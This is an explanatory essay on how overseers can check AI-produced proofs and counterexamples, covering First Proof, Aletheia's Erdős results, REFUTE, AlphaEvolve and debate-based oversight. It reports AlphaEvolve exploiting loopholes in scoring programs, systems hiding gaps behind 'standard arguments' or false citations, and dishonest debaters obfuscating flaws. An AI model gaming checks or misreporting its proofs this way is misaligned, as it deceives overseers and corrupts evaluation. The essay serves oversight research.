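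A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or had only a few errors that were easy to correct. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. On two more, at least one solution had a promising approach but needed substantial repair. No system made much progress on the remaining problem, which was in metric geometry.

Referees repeatedly found that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. In some solutions, the systems wrote that a crucial claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result. Because errors like these are spread unevenly through a proof, an overseer who checks steps at random will mostly see the careful parts. The overseer should probably start with the step the proof seems to rely on most.

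Abouzaid told Harvard's Inquiry & Impact that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The trial doesn't measure the referees' error rates, because their reports were the standard for deciding which solutions were correct.

Many tests of research mathematics don't ask for proofs because experts take so long to read them. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) mentions one with 100 research-level questions that have unique, well-defined answers. A grader can compare each answer with the known one in seconds. But a system can reach a right answer through a wrong argument, so an overseer learns little from such a test about whether the system's proofs are sound.

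The third batch, in October, changed the incentives. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the referees scored correctness separately from exposition and attribution, and that the burden of reading wrong proofs became part of the evaluation. The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and a problem that a system declined to answer scored zero. A system could therefore do better by admitting that it had no proof than by submitting a bad one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results:

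| System | Correct proofs, out of ten problems |
|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | 4 |
| Siege | 3 |
| Humanize | 0 |

Siege, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems, and three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. Proofs with small, easily fixed errors count as correct here. MerLean solved four problems, but if it answered all ten, six of its proofs were wrong, compared with two of Siege's. Siege might therefore be more useful to an overseer with little time.

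ProofCouncil's nine out of ten is impressive, but an overseer needs to know which proof is the exception. The second and third batches used different problems and scoring rules, so we can't combine their results into a single success rate or use the difference between them to measure progress.

### Testing the automatic referees

The referees' reports from the second batch show where experts found errors in realistic AI proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns some of these reports into a test for automatic checkers. The researchers dropped one system whose proofs were full of errors and filtered the remaining solutions. That left 16 proofs, three of them correct and 13 with a total of 24 known errors. The checkers could search the web, so the researchers blocked First Proof's website, where the referees' reports were public.

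On this test, a checker that rejected every proof without reading it would be right 81% of the time (13 out of 16). A useful report therefore has to give separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections. But the test has only three correct proofs, so a single false rejection raises the false rejection rate from 0% to 33%. This makes the test much better at measuring false acceptances.

When several models check the same proof, a technical failure can be miscounted as a vote. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly claimed to have solved a problem, and its argument was sent to three models for review. The Gemini and GPT reviewers rejected it on mathematical grounds. The request to Claude failed with a technical error, which the software recorded as a rejection, so the record showed a unanimous rejection by three reviewers. This did no harm because the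 proof was wrong. If the proof had been correct, the same failure would have added a vote against it from a model that had never read it.

### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

First Proof chooses problems whose answers are known. Google DeepMind tried a less controlled test in December 2025, when it ran its research agent Aletheia on 700 problems that Bloom's website of Erdős problems listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that Aletheia's built-in checker, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. People then reviewed them. They found 12 too ambiguous to grade and judged the other 200 as follows:

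| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a misread question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two-thirds of the gradable answers that passed the automatic check were wrong. The checker's false acceptance rate is a different figure, because it also depends on how many wrong answers the checker rejected. It rejected 488 answers. If all of those were wrong, it accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, or 22%. If some were correct, the checker rejected them by mistake, and its false acceptance rate was higher than 22%. Feng and colleagues did not have the rejected answers graded, so we don't know how many were correct.

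The checker accepted 22% of wrong answers, but correct answers were so rare that most of the answers it accepted were wrong. On easier problems, far fewer of the same checker's accepted answers would be wrong. For example, if half of 1,000 answers were correct and the checker accepted all of those plus 22% of the wrong ones, it would accept 500 correct answers and 110 wrong ones, so only 18% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

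Most of the people who made the first cut weren't experts in the relevant fields. They worked quickly to narrow the answers down to 27 for specialists, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their judgements less reliable. A few of the 137 "flawed" answers may therefore be correct.

The 50 answers to misread questions used valid reasoning but didn't answer the question Erdős meant, often because a technical term has more than one accepted meaning. Some of the problem statements were faulty. The website had copied one of them accurately from a paper in which Erdős had misstated the problem. Checking the proofs more carefully would not have revealed these errors.

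At least eight of the 13 fully successful answers were already in the literature. One was a simple counterexample to problem 397, which other AI systems later found independently. The problem then turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese test for choosing a mathematical olympiad team. The reviewers spent longer finding out whether the answers were new and addressed the right question than checking whether they were correct.

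Aletheia's results are a year old, and the First Proof scores suggest that newer systems produce a larger share of correct proofs. But the two trials used different problems, so we can't tell from them how large the improvement is.

### Why a counterexample can be hard to find

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models find counterexamples, using a benchmark called REFUTE. The benchmark consists of 324 wrong programs from Codeforces, a programming contest website. A model receives a problem and a wrong program, and has to produce an input for which the program gives the wrong answer.

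A packing problem illustrates the task. A bag holds 9 kilograms, and the aim is to pack the most valuable load. One item weighs 7 kilograms and is worth $8, and three others each weigh 3 kilograms and are worth $3. A program that always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram starts with the $8 item and then has no room for anything else. The three smaller items would have been worth $9 together, so this input is a counterexample to the claim that the program always finds the best load.

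Checking an answer in REFUTE requires no judgement. A script confirms that the input follows the problem's rules, and a computer then runs the wrong program and a correct one. If their outputs differ, the counterexample works. Anyone relying on the result has to trust the script, the correct program and the computer that runs them.

The models found few counterexamples, even when they could run code and try again:

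| Model | Estimated share of problems it could solve | Counterexamples found from the prompt alone | Counterexamples found with code execution (better of two set-ups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.0% |

The gap probably exists partly because someone solving a problem can choose a method they understand, while someone refuting a program has to follow another person's reasoning and find the mistake. Another likely reason is that a subtly wrong program works on most inputs. The typical program in REFUTE had passed 17 of the contest's tests before failing one, and some had passed every test until a human competitor found an input that made them fail.

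The refuter also needs to know the right answer for the input it proposes. Sinha and colleagues asked models to write a simple but slow program that solved the problem correctly, and compare its output with the wrong program's on random inputs. On average, 35% of the attempts ended with a false counterexample, usually because the model's supposedly correct program was wrong. The test rejected all of these because it ran a program that really was correct, so the models' frequent mistakes led to failed attempts but not to false acceptances.

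When o3-mini could read the correct program, its success rate rose only to 9.3%. DeepSeek-V3 improved more, from 4% to 15%, when it could use the correct program in a random search.

The comparison between solving and refuting is imperfect. The solving rates are estimated from the models' contest ratings and the difficulty of the problems, not measured directly. Sinha and colleagues also removed 58 programs that random inputs could break within a minute, so the benchmark excludes easy refutations. The models tested date from early 2025. The AI disproofs of 2026 show that newer systems can find some very difficult counterexamples, but they don't provide a comparable success rate.

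REFUTE also shows why a failed search is weak evidence that a claim is true. Every program in the benchmark was wrong, yet o3-mini on its own found valid counterexamples to fewer than 10% of them. An overseer who accepted a program whenever o3-mini found no valid counterexample would therefore have accepted more than 90% of these wrong programs. An overseer who accepted only counterexamples that passed the test would have accepted no wrong ones, provided the script and the correct program were reliable.

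CounterMATH applies a similar idea to university mathematics, with 1,216 statements and explanations from textbooks. It tests whether models can use examples to disprove statements and to distinguish closely related concepts. But some counterexamples at this level are infinite, so a grader can't always check them by running a program.

### How to test the difference directly

None of these experiments had the same people check both proofs and counterexamples for matched claims. The Loughborough mathematicians rejected every clearly flawed proof, while most of the teachers failed to accept Dina's correct counterexample. The people, the tasks and the kinds of error were all different, so these results don't show that proofs are easier to check.

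A direct test could use pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. The false claim about remainders from the Loughborough experiment has a natural partner, and each claim can supply one correct answer and one wrong one:

| Claim about whole numbers above 1 | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| If a number leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, so does one of its prime factors (true) | Proof: the number is odd, so its prime factors are odd. If they all left remainder 1, so would their product. | "Counterexample": 55, because its factor 5 leaves remainder 1. (This overlooks the factor 11.) |
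| If a number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so does one of its prime factors (false) | Counterexample: 9, whose only prime factor is 3. | "Proof": the number is odd, so its prime factors are odd. If they all left remainder 3, so would their product. |

Each checker would see only one of the four answers, chosen at random, because seeing the correct counterexample would reveal that the proof of the same claim is wrong. The researchers would record the time taken, the reason for each verdict and both error rates. A real test would need harder claims and wrong answers that AI systems had actually produced. The researchers could use Lean to establish which answers were correct, if people had checked the formal statements.

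The experiment should include infinite counterexamples and ones that depend on theorems, as well as ones that can be checked directly. Otherwise it would compare the easiest counterexamples with typical proofs. Some of the proofs and counterexamples should also be the same length. If errors were equally easy to catch in those, length would be a better explanation for the overall difference than the form of the argument.

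The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose graders accept 15% of wrong proofs and 5% of wrong counterexamples. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 140 independent judgements of wrong proofs and 140 of wrong counterexamples. That many judgements would be expensive to get from expert referees, who graded only 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch, but models could make them in a day.

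## How a claimed counterexample can be wrong

A claimed counterexample can be wrong because rounding hides a difference, because the object doesn't meet the claim's conditions, because the checker has a flaw, or because the object refutes a different claim from the one people meant. A test that catches one of these mistakes can easily miss the others.

### Rounding

Fermat's Last Theorem implies that a¹² + b¹² = c¹² has no solution in positive whole numbers. Two episodes of *The Simpsons* showed apparent solutions anyway:

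1782¹² + 1841¹² = 1922¹²

3987¹² + 4365¹² = 4472¹²

Both equations look right on a calculator with a ten-digit display. The two sides of the first equation are 40-digit numbers. According to the University of Toronto, one begins 2,541,210,258,614 and the other 2,541,210,259,314, so both round to 2.541210259 × 10³⁹. Checking whether each side is odd or even is enough to show that the equation is false. The left side is odd, because 1782¹² is even and 1841¹² is odd, but the right side is even.

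The second equation passes this test, since two odd numbers have an even sum. Both sides also end in 6, as Sondow and Sondow (2013) point out. The twelfth root of the left side is about 4472.000000007, according to Futility Closet's *A Near Miss* (2021), and a ten-digit display shows this as 4472. But the equation is false, because only the left side is divisible by 3. Both 3987 and 4365 are multiples of 3, so the sum of their twelfth powers is too, while 4472 isn't a multiple of 3, so its twelfth power isn't either.

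The second equation passes the odd-and-even test by design. David X. Cohen, who wrote for the show, found the near-misses with a computer search. He confirms in Appalachian State University's *A Futurama Math Conversation with David X. Cohen* that the improved version of the program checked for odd and even numbers. The program had already discarded every candidate that this test could expose, so viewers learned nothing by repeating it.

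Checking remainders after division by 13, which Cohen's program did not do, shows that both equations are false. A number's twelfth power leaves a remainder of 0 if the number is a multiple of 13, and 1 otherwise. None of the four numbers on the left sides is a multiple of 13, so each left side leaves a remainder of 1 + 1 = 2 and can't be a twelfth power.

Checking more digits helps only up to a point. Norvig (2015) gives a sum of two cubes that agrees with a third cube in the first 18 digits. Standard floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16, so a program could report that the two sides are equal when exact whole-number arithmetic shows that they differ.

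### A condition that the object doesn't meet

In 1956 Herbert Busemann and Clinton Petty asked a question about convex bodies, which are solid shapes without dents. If two convex bodies are symmetric about the same point, and every slice through that point is smaller in the first body than in the second, must the first body have the smaller volume?

The answer is yes in two dimensions, because the slices are line segments through the centre, so the first shape fits inside the second. In 1975 David Larman and Claude Ambrose Rogers showed that the answer is no in 12 or more dimensions, and other mathematicians gradually lowered that bound to 5. Richard Gardner proved in 1994 that the answer is yes in three dimensions, which left only the four-dimensional case open.

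In the same volume of the *Annals of Mathematics*, Gaoyong Zhang claimed that the answer to Busemann and Petty's question is no in four dimensions. Zhang relied on a theorem of Erwin Lutwak, whose work implies that the answer is no exactly when some symmetric convex body is not an intersection body. A body is an intersection body if we can spread nonnegative weight over all directions so that the body's radius in any direction equals the total weight on the directions perpendicular to it. Zhang claimed that the four-dimensional cube is not an intersection body.

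Alexander Koldobsky later showed that the four-dimensional cube is an intersection body after all. As Zhang explains in *A positive solution to the Busemann-Petty problem in R^4*, this exposed an error in a lemma of the 1994 paper. Zhang then proved that every symmetric convex body in four dimensions is an intersection body, which changed the answer to the Busemann-Petty problem in four dimensions from no to yes.

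For smooth bodies, the proof uses a formula for the weight in a given direction. Let A(z) be the volume of the slice perpendicular to that direction at distance z from the centre. Then

weight = −A″(0)/(16π²)

where A″ is the second derivative. The central slice of a symmetric convex body is always the largest, so A″(0) can't be positive and the weight can't be negative. For example, the slices of a four-dimensional ball of radius 1 are ordinary balls with volume (4π/3)(1 − z²)^(3/2), which gives A″(0) = −4π and a weight of 1/(4π) in every direction. The perpendicular directions form a sphere of area 4π, so the total weight is 1, which is the ball's radius.

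*An analytic solution to the Busemann-Petty problem on sections of convex bodies* explains informally why the answer changes at five dimensions. In five or more dimensions, the test involves third or higher derivatives, which convexity does not control.

The error lasted about three years, until Zhang submitted the correction in May 1997. One likely reason is that the false claim was close to a true one. No cube in five or more dimensions is an intersection body, as a different theorem in the 1994 paper correctly proves. The wrong answer also fit a trend, because mathematicians had been lowering the dimension for years. And although a cube is a familiar object, no routine calculation could confirm that this one lacked suitable weights. Readers could have asked for a specific direction in which the weight had to be negative. No such direction exists, so the request might have revealed the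 error.

The dispute over OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's conjecture is also about whether a condition is met.

### A flaw in the checker

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs that search for mathematical objects. A scoring program, usually written by the user, rates what they find, and the model then tries to improve on the best programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tests the system on 67 problems and describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which it got high scores by exploiting loopholes in the set-up. Tao, a mathematician on the project, called AlphaEvolve "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in a blog post reproduced in neonvagabond.xyz's *math discovery at scale*.

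One problem is to find the fewest triangles a large network can have, given the share of its pairs of points that are linked. Suppose we divide the points into equal groups and link every two points that are in different groups. With two groups, two random points are linked with probability 1/2, and there are no triangles. With three groups, two random points are linked with probability 2/3, and three random points form a triangle with probability 2/9.

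AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The scoring program plotted each network's share of triangles against its share of links, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and gave a higher score for a smaller area under the lines. But a straight line between two networks' points can pass through values that no network has. For example, one network can have a link share of 1/2 and no triangles, and another a link share of 2/3 and a triangle share of 2/9. Halfway between them, at a link share of 7/12, the line gives a triangle share of 1/9, or about 0.111. Alexander Razborov had proved that the true minimum there is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve chose networks that exploited these gaps, and its total area was smaller than the proven minimum.

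Georgiev and colleagues replaced the lines with limits that always hold. Removing links can't create triangles, so the minimum for a smaller share of links is never higher. Adding links raises the minimum by at most three times the increase in the share of links. In the example, the corrected program would give the two networks a triangle share of 2/9 at a link share of 7/12, which is higher than the true minimum but safe. With more networks, the limit gets closer to the true minimum, and the corrected search converged to Razborov's answer.

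The team could spot the mistake because they already knew the best possible score. On an open problem, the same score might have looked like a discovery.

In another problem, AlphaEvolve received impossibly high scores by proposing highly irregular functions that exploited the way a program estimated areas. Suppose a program measures a curve's height at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and averages the results. If the curve has very narrow spikes of height 1 at exactly those points and is zero elsewhere, the program will estimate its area as 1, although the true area is almost 0. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, which cannot contain such narrow spikes.

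A checker that tolerates small errors can also be exploited. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners equally far from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every corner has four others equally far from it. The first checker accepted approximately equal distances, and a search can satisfy such a checker by crowding corners together. If four corners lie within 0.00001 of each other, their distances from any other corner differ by at most 0.00001.

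The repaired program fixed the polygon's overall size and divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side. For the crowded corners, this multiplies the error by at least ten billion. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians had already achieved, but it found none with four.

Checkers can also reject correct answers. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that another benchmark, which has a hand-written checker for each open problem, dropped two problems in July 2026 because their checkers could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

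### An answer to a different question

A counterexample can be correct and correctly checked but still refute the wrong claim. Problem 728 on Bloom's website of Erdős problems asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where the factorial n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The sum a + b must exceed n by more than a chosen multiple of log n, and a and b must each be larger than a small fixed fraction of n. One example would refute the claim that no such numbers exist.

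The values a = b = n = 100 satisfy the problem as it was first worded. Both products are then 100! × 100!, and a + b exceeds n by 100, while log 100 is only about 4.6. For a larger multiple of log n, a larger n works. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about a library of Lean statements, explains that the original wording left out an upper limit on a + b − n. The corrected version requires a + b − n to lie between two chosen multiples of log n.

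If those multiples are 1 and 2, the example with 100 fails, because 100 is far more than 2 × log 100. But a = 6, b = 7 and n = 10 works, because 6! × 7! equals 10! and the excess of 3 lies between log 10 (about 2.3) and 2 × log 10 (about 4.6). *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) presents an AI system's proof that there are infinitely many such triples for any two multiples. The proved version also requires a and b to be below n by a fixed fraction, which rules out a = n.

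A single word can give a problem more than one reasonable reading. Problem 741 is about the density of sets of whole numbers, meaning the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set as N grows. For some sets, such as the numbers whose first digit is 1, this share never approaches a single value. These numbers make up about 5/9 of the numbers up to 1,999 but only 1/9 of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between these values. The set therefore has no exact density, but it has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved part of problem 741 for exact density and proved that part for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open. Announcing only the disproof would have left out the other two versions.

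Comparing the website with a paper by Erdős doesn't always reveal a misstated problem. In problem 75, which Feng and colleagues studied, the mistake was in Erdős's paper. A stronger version of the problem asks for an infinite network that needs ℵ₁ colours, the smallest uncountable number, although a large share of the points in every finite part have no links between them. The network should also have only ℵ₁ points, but the paper left out this condition. A Google DeepMind model answered the question as written, but its network has more than ℵ₁ points and so doesn't answer the intended question. Erdős had stated the original problem correctly in two other papers, so an overseer who compared all three would have had reason to question the wording.

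It can also be hard to say which version of a problem is the real one. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, Bloom said that an AI proof for problem 124 correctly answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but Feng and colleagues regard that wording of the question as flawed. A bad formal definition in Lean can cause the same confusion, as with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros.

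A counterexample to a misprinted statement is still useful, because it shows the wording needs to change. Feng and colleagues planned to propose new wording for the problems that Aletheia had answered in an unintended sense.

### Why a large search needs a better checker

An AI system can test many candidates and report only the ones that pass. Suppose it tests a million, one of which is a true counterexample. The checker accepts the true one but also wrongly accepts one in every 100,000 false candidates. The overseer then receives the true counterexample and about ten false ones, so a randomly chosen candidate has only about a 9% chance of being right, even though the checker classifies 99.999% of all candidates correctly. If the original claim is true, every candidate that passes is false.

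Cohen's search illustrates this. There are about ten million pairs of whole numbers up to 4,472. If the only test were whether a ten-digit display shows a whole number for the twelfth root of a¹² + b¹², well over a million pairs would pass because one number is too small to affect the display. The twelfth root of 1¹² + 4000¹², for example, is displayed as 4000. A person would dismiss those pairs immediately. By a rough estimate, a handful of less obvious pairs would also pass by luck, since the display shows six decimals and about one number in a million is close enough to a whole number.

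A large search is harmless if the checker never accepts a false candidate, as with the exact sums for Rybin's network.

The calculation also assumes that the search doesn't adapt to the checker's mistakes, but AlphaEvolve's does, because it builds on programs that scored well. Once one program finds a loophole, later programs can build on it, and false candidates may soon take all the top places. An error rate measured on ordinary candidates would then be far too low.

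### Precautions

The simplest precaution is to use exact whole numbers or fractions, but this can restrict the search. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements in which many points lie on many lines, they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates so that the program could decide exactly whether a point was on a line. Some arrangements don't fit on such a grid, so the search could not find them.

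If exact numbers are impractical, the checker can round against the candidate. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get around the corners of a corridor. They divided the object into small cells and counted only those that certainly stayed inside the corridor throughout. This showed that AlphaEvolve's sofa has a volume of at least 1.81; their best estimate was 1.84. Even the lower figure exceeds the estimates for two earlier designs, which were about 1.74 and 1.77.

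A theorem can sometimes show that an exact object exists near an approximate one. AlphaEvolve found positions for 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. The computed spheres could overlap, but the total overlap was so small that a mathematical argument guaranteed a nearby arrangement without overlaps. Anyone checking the result then has to trust that argument too.

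The overseer should also test the claim's conditions separately from its failure, and confirm that each test can reject something. Alpöge's map (P, Q, R) is a good example, because we can alter it to break one requirement at a time:

| Map | Determinant | Images of the three points | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P, Q, R) | −2 | All the same | Accept |
| (P², Q, R) | −4P, which varies | All the same | Reject |
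| (x, y, −2z) | −2 | All different | Reject |

A checker that looked only for points with the same image would wrongly accept the second map, and one that looked only at the determinant would accept the third. Only the altered maps expose these faults, because both checkers correctly accept the first map.

A program can run this kind of test many times. If a checker rejects 300,000 randomly altered witnesses and accepts none, the overseer can be about 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1 in 100,000 altered witnesses of that kind. But random changes may not reveal the loopholes that a search would exploit, so the overseer should also test extreme cases, such as polygons with crowded corners and curves with narrow spikes.

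Finally, the overseer can have someone write a second checker from the original statement of the claim, without copying the first checker's code. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar when they measured the area of overlapping triangles twice, first with a geometry library and then by estimating it from sample points. A second program can also catch software bugs, such as the one that made Mathematica compute wrong determinants.

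If the second checker also accepts one false candidate in 100,000, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first checker's, the expected number of false candidates that pass falls from ten to 0.0001. If half of the first checker's mistakes come from a misreading that the second shares, about five false candidates still pass. So the second checker's author should start from the original source, and from more than one version of it if possible.

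The search should not have access to the second checker, or it may learn to pass that one too. Adamczewski and Bloom take a similar precaution with Lean proofs. The model works in one isolated container, and a separate container with its own trusted copy of the statement checks the result. The second checker can also be slow, because it examines only the candidates that passed the first test. In the example with a million candidates, there were 11, and the overseer can check those with exact arithmetic, a formal proof or a patient person.

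## Using the difference to supervise AI systems

Time to check papers is already scarce in theoretical computer science. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in 2025 and again in 2026. *STOC 2027 Submissions*, the public list for the next edition, has 1,665. With three readers per submission, each of the 99 members of the selection committee would have about 50 to read. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* links the growth to AI tools, which let people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

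STOC now limits authors to five papers each and requires a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This rule makes sense for a conference that wants good talks, but a good talk is weak evidence that a proof is right. A paper with a correct counterexample from a model might be rejected because its author couldn't explain it, even if a reviewer could confirm the counterexample in minutes.

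### What an accepted claim is worth

Suppose an overseer receives 1,000 claims, of which 100 are valid, and every valid claim passes the check. If the checker also accepts 0.1% of the 900 invalid claims, about one bad claim gets through, and an accepted claim is right 99% of the time. If the checker accepts 10% of invalid claims, 90 get through. An accepted claim is then right only 53% of the time (100 out of 190). The figures are worse if valid claims are rarer:

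| Invalid claims that the checker accepts | Accepted claims that are right, if 10% of all claims are valid | Accepted claims that are right, if 1% are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |

An exact check of a finite object can do better than the top row. A model that reads proofs in ordinary language can do worse than the bottom row, as Aletheia's checker did when it accepted at least 22% of wrong answers.

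The table's figures are for one attempt per claim, but an AI system can rewrite a rejected argument and submit it again. If 10% of claims are valid and the checker's mistakes are independent, five attempts would raise a false acceptance rate of 10% to 41%, and only 21% of accepted claims would be right. A false acceptance rate of 0.1% would rise to 0.5%, and 96% of accepted claims would be right.

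### A review procedure

An overseer who wants to know whether a universal claim is true could proceed as follows:

1. Ask for a proof and a disproof at the same time, from separate runs with equal effort.
2. Require an explicit object wherever one is possible, along with any data that makes it easier to check.
3. Check the object independently of the system that found it.
4. Send everything else to a proof assistant or an expert, and leave the claim open if neither can settle it.

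A model asked only to prove a false claim can only fail or produce a wrong proof. Asking it to attempt both a proof and a disproof gives it a way to succeed honestly. This also tests the checker, because if both pass, the checker has made a mistake or the two answers use different versions of the statement.

The overseer should ask for different things depending on the kind of counterexample. For the Jacobian map, they should ask for the formula and the three points. For a counterexample that relies on theorems, they should ask for the calculation and a list of every theorem that connects the result to the claim. For an infinite family, they can ask for the rule and a few members worked out in full. They can reject the family immediately if any of those members fails; otherwise, the general argument goes to the fourth step.

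The independent check should use exact arithmetic and start from the original wording of the claim. In the fourth step, experts should begin with the definitions and final statement of a formal proof, or with the step that a written argument depends on most.

Suppose the overseer has 100 hours of expert time, a written argument takes ten hours to read, and a counterexample given as an explicit object takes 15 minutes to check. Checking 40 such counterexamples takes ten hours, which leaves time to read nine written arguments. If the counterexamples had also arrived as written arguments, the experts could have assessed only ten claims in total.

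### From a long argument to one alleged flaw

The overseer can also save time on written arguments by asking another AI system to look for mistakes. "This proof contains an error" is a "there exists" claim. If the second system names the false step and gives a counterexample to it, the overseer can confirm the error without reading the rest. Moh's two-line objection to Su's lemma worked like this.

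Christiano made the same argument about security flaws. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) proposed using it to oversee AI-written code by having a second model point out possible bugs. Recchia and colleagues describe an early experiment in which people who read a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. A critic can still miss errors.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which an AI system can defend its argument against a critic. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully, which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested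 in each setting.

One of their examples is about counting primes. Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She has to split her total between two halves of the range. At least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob, her opponent, picks it. Alice then splits that count, and so on:

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True counts |
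|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 + 11 | 15 + 10 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 7 + 4 | 6 + 4 |
| 51–75 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 3 + 3 |
| 51–62 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 |
| 51–56 | 2 | 2 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| 51–53 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge only has to confirm that each split adds up and that 51 is 3 × 17. For a range of a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 splits.

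But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and finding out may require an enormous amount of counting. In the theory, both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge is always right about the last small question. Under those assumptions, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

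PSPACE includes questions whose answers have no known short certificate. If Alice says that a formula is unsatisfiable, Bob can refute her with one satisfying assignment. If Bob has unlimited computing power and offers none, the judge can conclude that none exists. If Bob is a real AI system, the judge learns only that its search failed.

### Debates that real systems could run

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the need for unlimited power on the honest side. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

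1. Alice writes out every step of her argument.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else.

An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the argument requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The protocol also lets the judge question separate copies of each debater, which makes it harder for a dishonest one to stay consistent.

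Another version allows for human judges who disagree. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. She must estimate the chance that a judge would agree the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob objects, the question goes to the judges, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This works efficiently only if small errors in such estimates can't add up and change the conclusion.

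Slides by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras include a debate that ends in a direct check. One AI system says it can reverse the "one-way" function that Bitcoin relies on. The two systems argue about the method in terms that few judges could follow, until the second system lists some inputs and predicts that the method will fail on at least one. The first system then has to hand over its code, which doesn't work, so the judge can see who was right without knowing any cryptography.

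The 2023 protocol assumes that a person with enough time could have checked the whole argument, that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that those judgements have no systematic bias. A proof with every step written out meets these conditions fairly well, but one that relies on "standard arguments" for a crucial claim, as some did in First Proof, doesn't meet them until its author fills in the missing steps.

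### When nobody can find the flaw

The main attraction of the prime-counting debate was that Alice had to justify only the parts Bob questioned, and writing out every step gives that up. But such debates have a weakness that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that at least one is wrong but neither side can tell which.

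*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

Now suppose Alice says that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows from the fast test that she is wrong, but the debate requires him to name a range that contains a factor, which he can't do without factoring the number. Similarly, mathematicians know that the Mertens conjecture is false but can't name an exception. Such arguments also came up in Barnes's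 experiments.

Prover–estimator debate changes what Bob has to do:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims being true, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

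Alice earns points if Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they are wrong in the other. Suppose her argument has four subclaims, one of them is false and neither side knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 points three times out of four and loses 0.75 points one time in four. Her average gain is zero, so she can't profit from hiding the flaw even if Bob never finds it.

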